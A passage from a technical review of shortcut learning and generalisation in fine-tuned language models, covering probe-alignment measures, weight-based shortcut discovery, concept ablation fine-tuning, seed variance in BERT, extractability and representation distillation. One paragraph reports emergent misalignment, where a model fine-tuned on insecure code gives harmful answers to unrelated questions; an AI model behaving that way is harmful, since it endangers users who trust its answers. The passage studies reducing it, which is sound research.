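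$$\text{CDRE} = \frac{|w_l \cdot w_s|}{\|w_l\|\,\|w_s\|}$$

This is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. Singh hypothesizes that a shortcut does harm when its direction merges with the label's direction in the deeper layers, and that a shortcut with a separate direction is mostly harmless even if a probe can easily detect it.

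Singh tested this on two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three shortcuts. Singh added two artificial ones to SST-2, a data set of sentences labelled positive or negative. The first put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The second began positive sentences with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third shortcut was word overlap in MNLI, with the neutral and contradiction labels merged into one. Singh varied the share of training examples that followed the shortcut and trained new probes after every tenth of the training run.

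The capitals shortcut reduced accuracy the most. Llama's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 93.2% when no training examples followed the shortcut to 49.0% when 99% did, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. CDRE in the deeper layers rose early in training and stayed high. For the speaker prefix, the shortcut probe was nearly perfect, but CDRE was lower and accuracy fell less. Singh takes this as evidence that decodability alone doesn't predict failure.

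Singh then added a term to the training loss that penalizes alignment between the two directions. The table gives results at 99% for a larger training set of 10,000 examples. The gap is the difference in accuracy between a test set where the shortcut always works and one where it is absent or uninformative.

| Shortcut | Model | Gap, ordinary training | Accuracy without the shortcut | Same, with the penalty |
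|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 30.2 | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 37.4 | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 14.0 | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 11.5 | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 15.0 | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 13.0 | 81.3% | 91.3% |

The penalty helped with capitals and overlap but not with the speaker prefix, where CDRE was already below 0.01. Singh concludes that CDRE can show in advance whether such a penalty is worthwhile. However, all four gains are exactly 10.0 points, an odd coincidence across two models and two tasks, and the result needs replication. In the separate runs that tracked CDRE during training, it was in much the same range for the speaker prefix (roughly 0.08 to 0.15) as for word overlap (roughly 0.06 to 0.15), so no threshold separates the supposedly harmless shortcut from the harmful one.

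The speaker prefix isn't clearly harmless either. Its gap for Llama is 14.0 points, almost as large as the gap for word overlap. A model that performed equally well without the prefix would have almost no gap, so Llama seems to use it, even though the CDRE was only 0.007. This is consistent with the two-direction model, in which a classifier can put weight on two perpendicular directions at once.

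CDRE also doesn't measure the direction that the model's classifier uses. It compares two probes, and the label probe's direction can predict the label but may differ from the classifier's. The SST-2 probes were trained on only 100 examples, far fewer than the number of activations in a layer, so many directions would have fitted those examples equally well. CDRE needs a label for the shortcut, so it can only assess shortcuts that someone already suspects.

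### Reading shortcuts from a classifier's weights

It is hard to list the shortcuts a model might be using when it makes no visible mistakes. In Singh's experiment with capitals, a first Llama model misclassified only 7 of its 10,000 training examples, so a method that looks for patterns among the errors had very few to examine. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2026) presents BEE, a method that looks for shortcuts in the classifier's weights and doesn't need any examples on which the shortcut fails.

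BEE starts from a pretrained model *M* that turns whole inputs and short phrases into vectors in the same space. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The researcher adds a linear classifier on top of *M*. Each class starts with a weight vector equal to the vector of its own name, so the weights for "landbird" begin at *M*("landbird").
2. Ordinary training on the labelled data moves the weights. If forests predict landbirds in the training data, the weights for "landbird" drift towards the vector for "forest".
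3. A keyword extractor collects candidate phrases from the texts, or from captions if the inputs are images. A language model and a dictionary of word relations remove phrases that belong to the meaning of a class.
4. BEE scores each remaining phrase by how much closer it lies to one class than to the class it matches least.

For a phrase *c* and a class *k* with trained weights *w*ₖ, the score is

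$$s_{k}(c) = w_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'} \cdot M(c)$$

Subtracting the smallest similarity removes phrases that resemble every class equally. If "chest examination" has a similarity of 0.5 with one diagnosis and 0.1 with the other, its score for the first is 0.4, whereas a phrase with 0.5 for both would score 0. BEE sorts the phrases by score and cuts the list where the curve of sorted scores bends most sharply, so the researcher doesn't have to choose how many phrases to keep.

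Păduraru and colleagues applied BEE to two text data sets, CivilComments and a set of doctors' notes on chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. The task for the notes was to predict whether the examination had found a disease. BEE linked "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to the label "no finding". Notes about sick patients tend to name the disease, while notes about healthy ones often say that the examination showed nothing wrong.

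The researchers then added "chest examination" to every note, which doesn't alter any correct label. The share of healthy cases that the classifier recognised rose by 2.1 percentage points, and the share of diseased cases it recognised fell by 2.2. They also wrote a sentence that mentioned both phrases and stated that each examination had found disease, and the classifier still answered "no finding". These results are evidence that the classifier uses the phrases, although adding "chest examination" had a small average effect for a phrase that BEE ranked among the strongest.

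On CivilComments, the phrases for offensive comments included "troll", "hypocrisy" and "hate". It is doubtful that these are shortcuts, since a comment that calls someone a troll may well be offensive for that reason. BEE counts a phrase as spurious if it passes the filter in the third step and scores highly in the fourth, so it relies on the filter's language model and dictionary to separate spurious phrases from causal ones. The phrases were still useful. Păduraru and colleagues removed from the training data every group that contradicted the shortcut, then trained classifiers with a penalty that pushed the weights of the two classes to be equally close to each of BEE's phrases. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 18.6% to 31.3%, while the same penalty with random phrases gave 19.1%.

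The paper claims that the shortcuts BEE finds persist after full fine-tuning and transfer to other models. The main evidence for both claims comes from image classifiers. BEE had linked firefighters to the class "fire truck" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers then generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl alone and 1,000 of a peafowl with firefighters, none containing a fire truck. A classifier based on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, recognised every peafowl pictured alone but only 5.3% of those pictured with firefighters. It labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firefighters "fire truck". Ten other ImageNet models were also less accurate when firefighters were present, with accuracies from 4.6% to 81.5%.

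For text, Păduraru and colleagues trained only linear classifiers on the frozen vectors of an embedding model. Those experiments don't show whether a language model would pick up the same shortcuts if fine-tuning changed all its weights, as it usually does.

### Making two features compete

HANS separates features that usually occur together and tests which one a model uses. The same idea can help rank many features. Suppose every training text is either Spanish code, labeled X, or English prose, labeled Y. A classifier can label all of these texts correctly by detecting either the language or the presence of code. Its answers on Spanish prose and English code then show which feature it learned.

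Researchers applied this design to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, using 37 features that included language, capital letters, hedging, lying and a planted random string. Language models wrote most of the passages and checked that each had the intended properties. The researchers could build complete grids for 663 pairs of features, and they trained on each diagonal in turn, which gave 1,326 contests. In each contest they compared a fully fine-tuned model with a linear probe on the original model's activations, averaged over the passage.

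For features *A* and *B*, let *D*(*A*, *B*) be the classifier's average log-odds in favour of *A*'s answer on the two kinds of text it hasn't seen. The researchers gave each feature a single number *S*, its feature strength, chosen so that across all pairs

$$D(A,B) \approx S_A - S_B$$

The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one the classifier follows, just as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of a game. If language has strength 8 and code has strength 3, the predicted log-odds that the classifier follows the language are 5, which means odds of about 148 to 1. Strengths fitted without a given pair correctly predicted which feature the classifier would follow in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

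For probes, a short calculation explains much of the ranking. Suppose that switching feature *A* moves the average activation by a vector *u*, and switching *B* moves it by *v*. Relative to the overall average, the two training classes then lie at (*u* + *v*)/2 and −(*u* + *v*)/2, so a simple probe points along *u* + *v*. A text that has *A* but not *B* lies at (*u* − *v*)/2, and its score is

$$(u+v)\cdot\frac{u-v}{2} = \frac{\|u\|^2-\|v\|^2}{2}$$

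The score is positive if *u* is longer than *v*. The probe follows whichever feature changes the activations more, and the experimental results roughly fit this pattern.

Fine-tuning can change the activations, so the calculation no longer applies, and the two rankings differ. The rank correlation between probe strengths and fine-tuning strengths was 0.63 across the 37 features, and the correlation across pairs was 0.52. The researchers call this weak. Planted strings, for example, were far stronger in fine-tuning than their small effect on the average activation would suggest. An instruction in the prompt to classify by a particular feature usually moved the fine-tuned model towards that feature but barely moved the probe. So a probe and a fine-tuned model can learn different rules from the same examples, and it isn't safe to use one to infer what the other has learned.

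Part of the disagreement comes from which token positions the probe uses. Probes on the final token, just before the model answers, matched the fine-tuning ranking much better than probes on the passage average. In three larger models, the rank correlation with the fine-tuning strengths from Qwen3-1.7B was 0.86 to 0.89 for final-token probes and 0.65 to 0.71 for passage-average probes.

Feature strength describes which feature a model tends to learn under a given training method when two features predict the label equally well. Finding out which feature an existing model uses requires testing that model on texts where the features conflict. Feature strength also doesn't directly apply to ordinary data, where a shortcut typically holds for most examples but not all. A single number per feature can also hide interactions. A model fine-tuned on happy confident texts and sad hedged texts learned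 mood, but another trained on the reverse pairing learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced models that used neither and gave the same answer to nearly every text.

The design also assumes that the chosen features are the only relevant differences between the classes. The researchers checked that passage length and topic did not predict the winners, but they could have missed a third property that always accompanies one of the two features. They used AI tools for most of the programming, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. One researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall picture is right at about 80%.

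### Removing a direction

A more direct test of use is to remove a feature from the activations and see what changes. If *v* is a direction of length 1 and *h* is an activation vector, the operation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

This sets the component of *h* along *v* to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the two-direction model, removing the overlap direction turns the activations (−1, +1) of a misleading pair into (−1, 0). The shortcut classifier's score changes from +0.8 to −0.2, so its answer changes from "entailment" to the correct one. The sound classifier's score stays at −1.

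Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, apply this operation during fine-tuning. They look for directions that represent unwanted concepts, using sparse autoencoders or a statistical method that finds the main directions of variation in the activations, and then remove those directions at every training step. Since the removed component is always zero, training can't reduce the loss by relying on it and has to use what remains. The method doesn't require changing the training data or supplying examples in which the shortcut fails.

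Concept ablation fine-tuning was tested on three tasks. Two were multiple-choice tasks with a spurious correlation in the training data. The third concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method made these answers about ten times less common without lowering performance on the training task. This is evidence that the removed directions helped produce the harmful answers, which a probe or a cosine similarity could not have established.

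The method still depends on someone recognising an unwanted concept among the candidate directions. If a direction has a misleading label, ablating it could remove something harmless. The model may also represent the unwanted concept along other directions, which the ablation leaves in place. The model may therefore still use the concept even if ablation makes no difference, and a direction whose ablation does make a difference may have carried more than the labelled concept.

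Removing a feature is also the wrong remedy when the task needs that feature. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa lost accuracy after they deleted overlap information from it. This shows that the model depended on the deleted directions, but not whether that dependence was harmful or legitimate. To determine that, a researcher also needs examples where relying on overlap would give the wrong answer.

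## Why equally accurate runs rely on different features

Deleting a direction from a model shows what that model relies on. Another copy, fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights on the same data, may rely on something else and be just as accurate. Part of the difference comes from chance during fine-tuning. Pretraining also affects which features a model relies on, because it makes some easier to use than others.

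### One hundred copies of BERT

The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned performed almost identically on MNLI. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the development set, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. All 100 mislabeled the same 526 of the 9,815 sentence pairs.

The copies differed much more on HANS. On examples where the overlap rule gives the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%. On examples where it gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%. The spread was even wider for some of the five sentence types in that group.

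| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
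| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

McCoy and colleagues don't say how many copies followed the overlap rule, and there is no obvious cutoff in the scores for deciding which did. A copy that always applied the rule would score 0% on these pairs, and one that guessed would score 50%. Every copy got some of the pairs right, but even the best did little better than guessing.

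The copies varied much less in their use of the two narrower rules. No copy scored above 14% on pairs that break the rule for unbroken stretches of words, or above 24% on pairs that break the rule for complete grammatical units. Chance during fine-tuning thus affected how strongly a copy relied on general word overlap, but all 100 copies made the errors expected from following the two narrower rules.

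The choice of pretrained model can change which shortcuts a fine-tuned model uses. *UNMASK* tested BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but longer pretraining, using three fine-tuning seeds for each. In every run, word overlap shifted the model's probability of "entailment" by an average of 11 to 15 percentage points. Three shortcuts for the label "contradiction" affected BERT but had no such effect on RoBERTa with any seed.

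Ordinary test scores offer little help in choosing between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning BERT-base 1,000 times on MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the test set. Most of the differences in scores came from which examples happened to be in each set. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited supply of similar examples. BERT-large was less stable, with a corresponding estimate of 2.08 points.

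### Straight lines between models

The loss surface gives the model's loss for every possible setting of its weights. McCoy and colleagues suggested that this surface has many local minima where the model fits MNLI about equally well. If so, the order of the training examples and the classifier's initial weights could determine where a run ends up.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this idea on the same 100 copies. They took two models with weights *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ and mixed them in different proportions:

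$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B, \quad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1$$

At α = 0.5, for example, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two models. The two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low for every mixture. A rise in loss along the way is a barrier, and its height is

$$BH = \sup_{\alpha}\big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big]$$

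If both models have a loss of 0.4 and their average has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.3 high. This measure can miss a bump in the middle of the line. For example, if the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.3, rises to 0.45, falls back to 0.3 and returns to 0.5, the barrier height is 0 because no point on the line is worse than its ends, yet a ridge of 0.15 separates two low regions. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any segment of the line.

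They estimated this gap for every pair of copies from the loss on 512 MNLI validation examples, then grouped copies with small gaps between them. This produced two groups without using any HANS data. The 12 copies in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, and none scored above about 16%. The other 88 averaged 30.1%. Twelve is the closest available estimate of how many runs followed the overlap rule, although many in the larger group also relied on it to some extent.

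Models in the larger group tended to follow the rule for complete grammatical units, which requires some awareness of sentence structure. Models in the smaller group treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words, and they tended to do better on the pairs that break the grammatical rule. The groups therefore differ partly in which shortcut they use, and a model in the larger group hasn't necessarily learned the task.

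The smaller group may contain worse models, since its average accuracy on MNLI was 83.9%, compared with 84.4% for the larger group. Juneja and colleagues point out that even the best of the smaller group's 12 models was 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's average on HANS, but only 1.0 below it on MNLI. However, the gap between the two groups' averages is larger on MNLI (2.5 standard deviations) than on HANS (1.9). A better argument against the objection is that copies with higher MNLI accuracy tended to do worse on pairs that break the grammatical rule, which general quality would not explain.

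Juneja and colleagues again found two groups of models on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The smaller group generalised worse. Some models near the boundary moved into the larger group late in training, but those near the centre of either group moved further towards it. More training would therefore not have moved most of the weaker models into the larger group. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one model out of 48 stood apart from the rest and did better than the others on sentences from new sources.

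The division into groups may also be specific to BERT. RoBERTa did much better on the misleading overlap pairs and showed no clear groups, although the barriers between its copies were about as high. The groups are not completely separate either, since a curved path of nearly constant MNLI loss joined a copy that did well on HANS to one that did badly. Models along that path had a higher loss on HANS, so many settings of the weights with almost the same MNLI loss apparently generalise poorly.

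### How easily a model can read each feature

Local minima may explain why the copies differ, but not why so many of them favour word overlap when BERT's activations contain better information. According to *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), a probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy. Lovering, Jha and colleagues proposed that a fine-tuned model's choice of feature depends on how extractable each feature is after pretraining and how many counterexamples to the shortcut the training data contain.

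They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the labels for a feature to someone who already has the texts. The sender and receiver divide the labels into blocks. The first block has *n*₁ labels and costs one bit per label. Both sides then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far, use it to predict the next block, and repeat this until they have sent everything. The total cost is

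$$\mathrm{MDL} = n_1 - \sum_{i=2}^{m}\sum_{j \in B_i}\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

Here *B*ᵢ is the *i*th block, and *p*ᵢ₋₁ is the probability from the classifier trained on the earlier blocks. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99%, sending that label takes about 0.014 bits. At 50% it takes 1 bit, and at 10% it takes 3.3 bits. An extractable feature has a low MDL because the classifier becomes accurate after training on only a few labels. If the classifier overfits and makes confident mistakes, sending the labels can take more than one bit per label.

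Lovering and colleagues call the feature that always determines the label the target, *t*, and, they call the other feature the shortcut, *s*. They compare how easy the two are to extract using the ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*), which is above 1 when the target is easier. In their first experiment, they trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, and the target varied.

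| Target feature | MDL of shortcut (thousand bits) | MDL of target (thousand bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers match | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers match | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers match | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

At first, half of the 200,000 training sequences had both features and half had neither, so the shortcut predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then replaced some sequences with counterexamples, which had the shortcut but not the target and so had the same label as sequences with neither feature. When the target was the presence of a 1, replacing 0.1% of the data was enough for the network to make no errors. But the network still made errors when the target was a match between the first and last numbers, even if counterexamples made up a large share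 of the data.

They then fine-tuned language models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In one task, the target feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" creates a counterexample, because the sentence becomes ungrammatical but keeps the singular noun before the verb. The study used 20 such pairs of features, with 2,000 training sentences for each pair and between 0% and 50% counterexamples.

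The ratio was a good guide to which models would succeed. Lovering and colleagues found rank correlations between the ratio and average test score of 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. When the target was much easier to extract than the shortcut, the model learned the target even without counterexamples. When the shortcut was easier, the model needed many more counterexamples to stop using it. The correlation was only 0.14 for a recurrent network with pretrained word vectors but no other pretraining. That network needed 50% counterexamples for most tasks, whatever the ratio.

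The same account fits the MNLI results. The 261 training pairs that contradict the overlap rule make up less than 0.07% of the training set, which is below the smallest nonzero share that Lovering and colleagues tested. If BERT extracts overlap more easily than sentence structure, so few counterexamples should have little effect. The account is also consistent with the large improvement after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS.

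The correlations don't show that extractability causes a model to choose a feature. Lovering and colleagues also let all of the classifier's weights change when they measured MDL, so the measurement is less independent of fine-tuning than a linear probe would be. A low MDL means that a model quickly learns a feature when trained on that feature alone, so it is not very surprising that the model tends to choose that feature during fine-tuning. Still, the measurement separates features that a model can easily use from those it merely contains.

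### The same test with rewards

Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text and receives a numerical reward instead of a correct label. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether extractability also matters in reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The model received a reward for positive text if the prompt contained the target feature, and for negative text if it did not. A separate model scored how positive the text was.

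In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target was a rating above six, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating. When training included no counterexamples, GPT-2 generally earned more reward on prompts with only one of the two features if the target was easier to extract. It also needed more counterexamples when the target was harder to extract. For three increasingly difficult tasks, it needed 1%, 5% and 50% counterexamples before it did well on prompts that had the shortcut but not the target.

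For prompts that had the target without the shortcut, a combination absent from training, counterexamples helped with the rating task but not with most of the others. GPT-2 may have learned to recognise the kinds of prompt it had seen without learning which feature mattered. In the hardest task, a large share of counterexamples also reduced the reward on prompts with both features. At 50% counterexamples, only a quarter of the training prompts have the target, so a model that always writes negative text is right three times out of four.

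Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, because they considered training to have failed in those runs. Their results therefore describe which feature successful runs come to rely on. They used versions of GPT-2 with one shortcut at a time, so it is uncertain how well the pattern applies to much larger models trained on human preferences.

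### The pretraining lottery

All 100 copies of BERT began with the same pretrained weights, so any given feature was equally extractable in all of them at the start. In models pretrained with different seeds, the same feature may be more extractable in some than in others. Yang and Park (2026) examined this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using 278 small transformers that differed only in their pretraining seed.

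The models learned about an artificial world of 5,175 cities with known coordinates. The training text stated relations between cities, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", but never gave the coordinates. To predict the relations well, a model had to form some internal representation of where the cities are. Pretraining freely mixed cities in the Americas with cities in the rest of the world.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to find the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test mixed cities from the two regions, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. A model with a good map of the whole world should handle the mixed cases, while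 one that had learned something specific to each region would fail.

The final pretraining losses of all 278 models were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on mixed cases ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

| Best accuracy on mixed cases during fine-tuning | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 3 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 |
| 0.205 or less | 216 |

Random answers would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park set the bottom tier's limit at 0.205 because models that had never seen the two regions together in pretraining scored up to 0.20. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30, so a majority vote among the models could easily give the wrong answer.

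Neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on familiar cases identified those 15 models. Only 2 of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, about as many as expected by chance. On held-out cases from within one region, the models' median accuracy was 0.89, and those that failed on mixed cases did as well as those that succeeded. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from checkpoints with almost exactly the same loss, and these models' accuracy on mixed cases still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453.

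The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park selected 43 pretrained models at random and fine-tuned each with ten seeds. Differences between the pretrained models accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy on mixed cases. In a separate test with seven models, the share was 90%, but it was inflated because they had chosen those models to cover the full range of results. Accuracy depended more on the fine-tuning seed for models in the second-lowest tier, one of which scored anywhere from 0.093 to 0.308.

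The copies of BERT show that fine-tuning seeds can matter a lot even when pretraining is identical. The share of variance due to pretraining must therefore depend on the model and the task. BERT may be like the second-lowest tier, with a representation that allows good generalisation but doesn't ensure it. Nobody has tested this comparison directly.

Neither the initial weights nor the data order makes a pretraining seed good on its own. Yang and Park took ten pretraining runs, paired each run's initial weights with the data order from every other run, and pretrained the 90 new combinations. A run's original score predicted almost nothing about how well its weights would do with another order, or its order with other weights.

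### Giving a model a better representation

A correlation between pretraining runs and later accuracy doesn't show that the representation is responsible, so Yang and Park changed the representation directly. In the first experiment, they converted each city's true coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers and added it to the model's activations wherever the city appeared, during pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed cases rose from 0.17 to 0.90.

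To test whether the added vector helped just by giving each city a unique label, the researchers shuffled the coordinates, so that every city still had its own consistent vector but the map was wrong. These models scored 0.87 on familiar cases but again 0.17 on mixed cases, so the improvement depended on the correct geometry. These runs used a separate version of the training program, so their scores can be compared with one another but not with those of the 278 models.

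The second experiment used a representation that a model had learned for itself. Yang and Park took one of the three best models as a teacher and trained a poor model, the recipient, to match its activations at layer 5 of 6. This representation distillation adds the following term to the recipient's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RD} = \|h_5(x;\theta)-h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\|^2$$

Here *h*₅ is the vector of layer-5 activations for text *x*. The researchers first trained the recipient with this term on ordinary pretraining text, which contained no examples of the angle task. They then fine-tuned it on the angle task and kept the term in the loss.

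The comparison method was behaviour distillation, which trains the recipient to give the same next-token probabilities as the teacher but doesn't require their internal activations to match.

| Treatment | First recipient | Second recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Behaviour distillation | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Behaviour distillation at five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 |
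| Representation distillation | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Behaviour distillation brought the recipients' outputs closer to the teacher's, but their accuracy on mixed cases stayed in the bottom tier. So two models can make nearly the same predictions on pretraining text and still differ in what they can learn from fine-tuning.

Representation distillation raised accuracy on mixed cases from 0.080 to 0.320, even though the model's pretraining had kept the two regions completely apart. Accuracy after behaviour distillation was 0.078. None of the 25 runs that supplied the missing relations between the regions after pretraining scored above 0.205.

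The improvement depended on continued distillation from the teacher. When Yang and Park removed the distillation term during fine-tuning, one recipient reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. Even with the full procedure, the recipients stayed far below the 0.90 that models reached with the true coordinates.

### Fitting a task without changing the representation

Most of the poor models did well on familiar cases, which is puzzling if they lacked a suitable representation. Yang and Park suspected that fine-tuning had fitted those cases by reshaping the representation. They tested this by adding a penalty for moving the layer-5 activations away from a reference, the model's earlier activations, which they updated at intervals.

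With this penalty, accuracy on familiar cases ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 instead of staying near its maximum. Models that did well on familiar cases also tended to do well on mixed ones, with a correlation of 0.67, up from 0.51 under ordinary fine-tuning. Poor models could no longer compensate by changing their representation as quickly, so they often failed to learn even the familiar cases.

Accuracy under the penalty also predicted which models would make good teachers better than accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning did. Yang and Park distilled the representations of each of 274 models into the same recipient model. The recipient's accuracy on mixed cases correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's accuracy under the penalty. In a smaller experiment with 29 teachers, it correlated at −0.21 with the teacher's accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning. A model's ordinary out-of-distribution score therefore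 reflects both how good its representation was before fine-tuning and how fine-tuning changed it.

### The test in Pythia

To see whether representation distillation works in models trained on real text, Yang and Park fine-tuned the ten available pretraining seeds of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M on facts about 400 invented people, 60 cities and 20 countries. The training text gave each person's city and each city's country. For 240 of the people, it also included a question and answer about which country they lived in. Yang and Park then tested the models on the same question about the other 160 people. To answer it, a model had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

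The worst of the ten Pythia-160M models scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers distilled a stronger model's activations into it at layer 10 of 12, the score rose to 0.403. A control that used the same procedure with the weak model's own pretrained activations as the target scored 0.256. Each condition had four fine-tuning seeds, and every run with the stronger model as teacher beat every control run. Distillation at layer 2 did no better than the control.

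For Pythia-410M, Yang and Park used two teachers and two recipients and varied the layer and strength of distillation. At layers 20 and 22 of the model's 24, every distilled run beat every control run in 22 of 24 combinations. In one setting at layer 22, the first recipient averaged 0.528 across the two teachers, compared with 0.417 for the control and 0.278 for ordinary fine-tuning. At layer 16, the teachers added little. An earlier trial at layers 8 and 12 with stronger distillation did not beat the control, and Yang and Park chose the later settings in response. The transfer can therefore work in these models, but only with a suitable layer and strength.

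One of the two teachers scored just 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as the first recipient. Yang and Park had selected it because it did best when they restrained changes to its activations. Its representation still raised the recipient's score to around 0.5. As in the artificial world, a poor score after ordinary fine-tuning did not mean the pretrained representation was poor.

### Choosing a good run in advance

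Yang and Park found no property of a pretrained model that reliably predicts, before fine-tuning, which runs will generalise well. They tried geometric measures such as the number of dimensions that the activations occupy, and how well a mapping fitted to cities in one region predicts coordinates in the other. None of these correlated with later accuracy on mixed cases more strongly than 0.16 in either direction. The interventions show that the representation affects how a model generalises, but not which property of the representation is responsible.

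The best measure was a linear probe trained to predict the answer to the angle task from the pretrained model's activations. Of the 27 models with the highest probe scores, 7 were among the 15 good runs, compared with the 1 or 2 expected by chance. The probe still missed the other 8 good runs, and it requires labelled examples of the new task.

Fine-tuning with the penalty gave a more reliable test without any mixed cases. Accuracy on familiar cases separated models that generalised from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen model that generalised had about a 95% chance of scoring higher than one that didn't. However, the test requires fine-tuning every candidate, and Yang and Park developed it in an artificial world with very small transformers. Pythia-410M, the largest model in their study, is also small by current standards, so it is unclear whether the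 same differences between seeds occur in much larger language models.

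## Measuring agreement between whole representations

When Yang and Park trained one model to match another's representation, they compared the activations number by number. That comparison is too strict for measuring how similar two separately trained models are, because the models can hold the same information in different neurons. Researchers instead use scores that each ignore certain differences between models, and the meaning of a high score depends on which differences it ignores.

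### Scores computed from activations

Suppose two models process the same *n* sentence pairs. Let *A* hold the activations of one layer of the first model, with a row for each neuron and a column for each sentence pair, and let *B* hold the activations of a layer of the second model in the same format. Subtracting each row's mean leaves only the variation between inputs. The two matrices can have different numbers of rows, but their columns must list the sentence pairs in the same order.

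One neuron in the first model might respond to word overlap and another to negation. The second model might have the same two neurons in the opposite order, or it might spread both properties over two neurons. In either case, a rotation of the activation space (counting neuron swaps as rotations) turns one representation into the other. Rotations change the coordinates but preserve all distances and angles between inputs. The usual reason for ignoring rotations, given in *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), is that separate training runs can arrive at the same computation with the neurons permuted or rotated.

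Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, call the current standard, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\|AB^\top\|_F^2}{\|AA^\top\|_F\,\|BB^\top\|_F}$$

The norm with subscript *F* is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA can also be understood through a table for each model, containing the dot products between every two inputs' activation vectors. The table shows how similar the inputs are in that model. CKA is the cosine between the two models' tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it along one direction generally changes CKA, because CKA depends on how much the activations vary along each direction.

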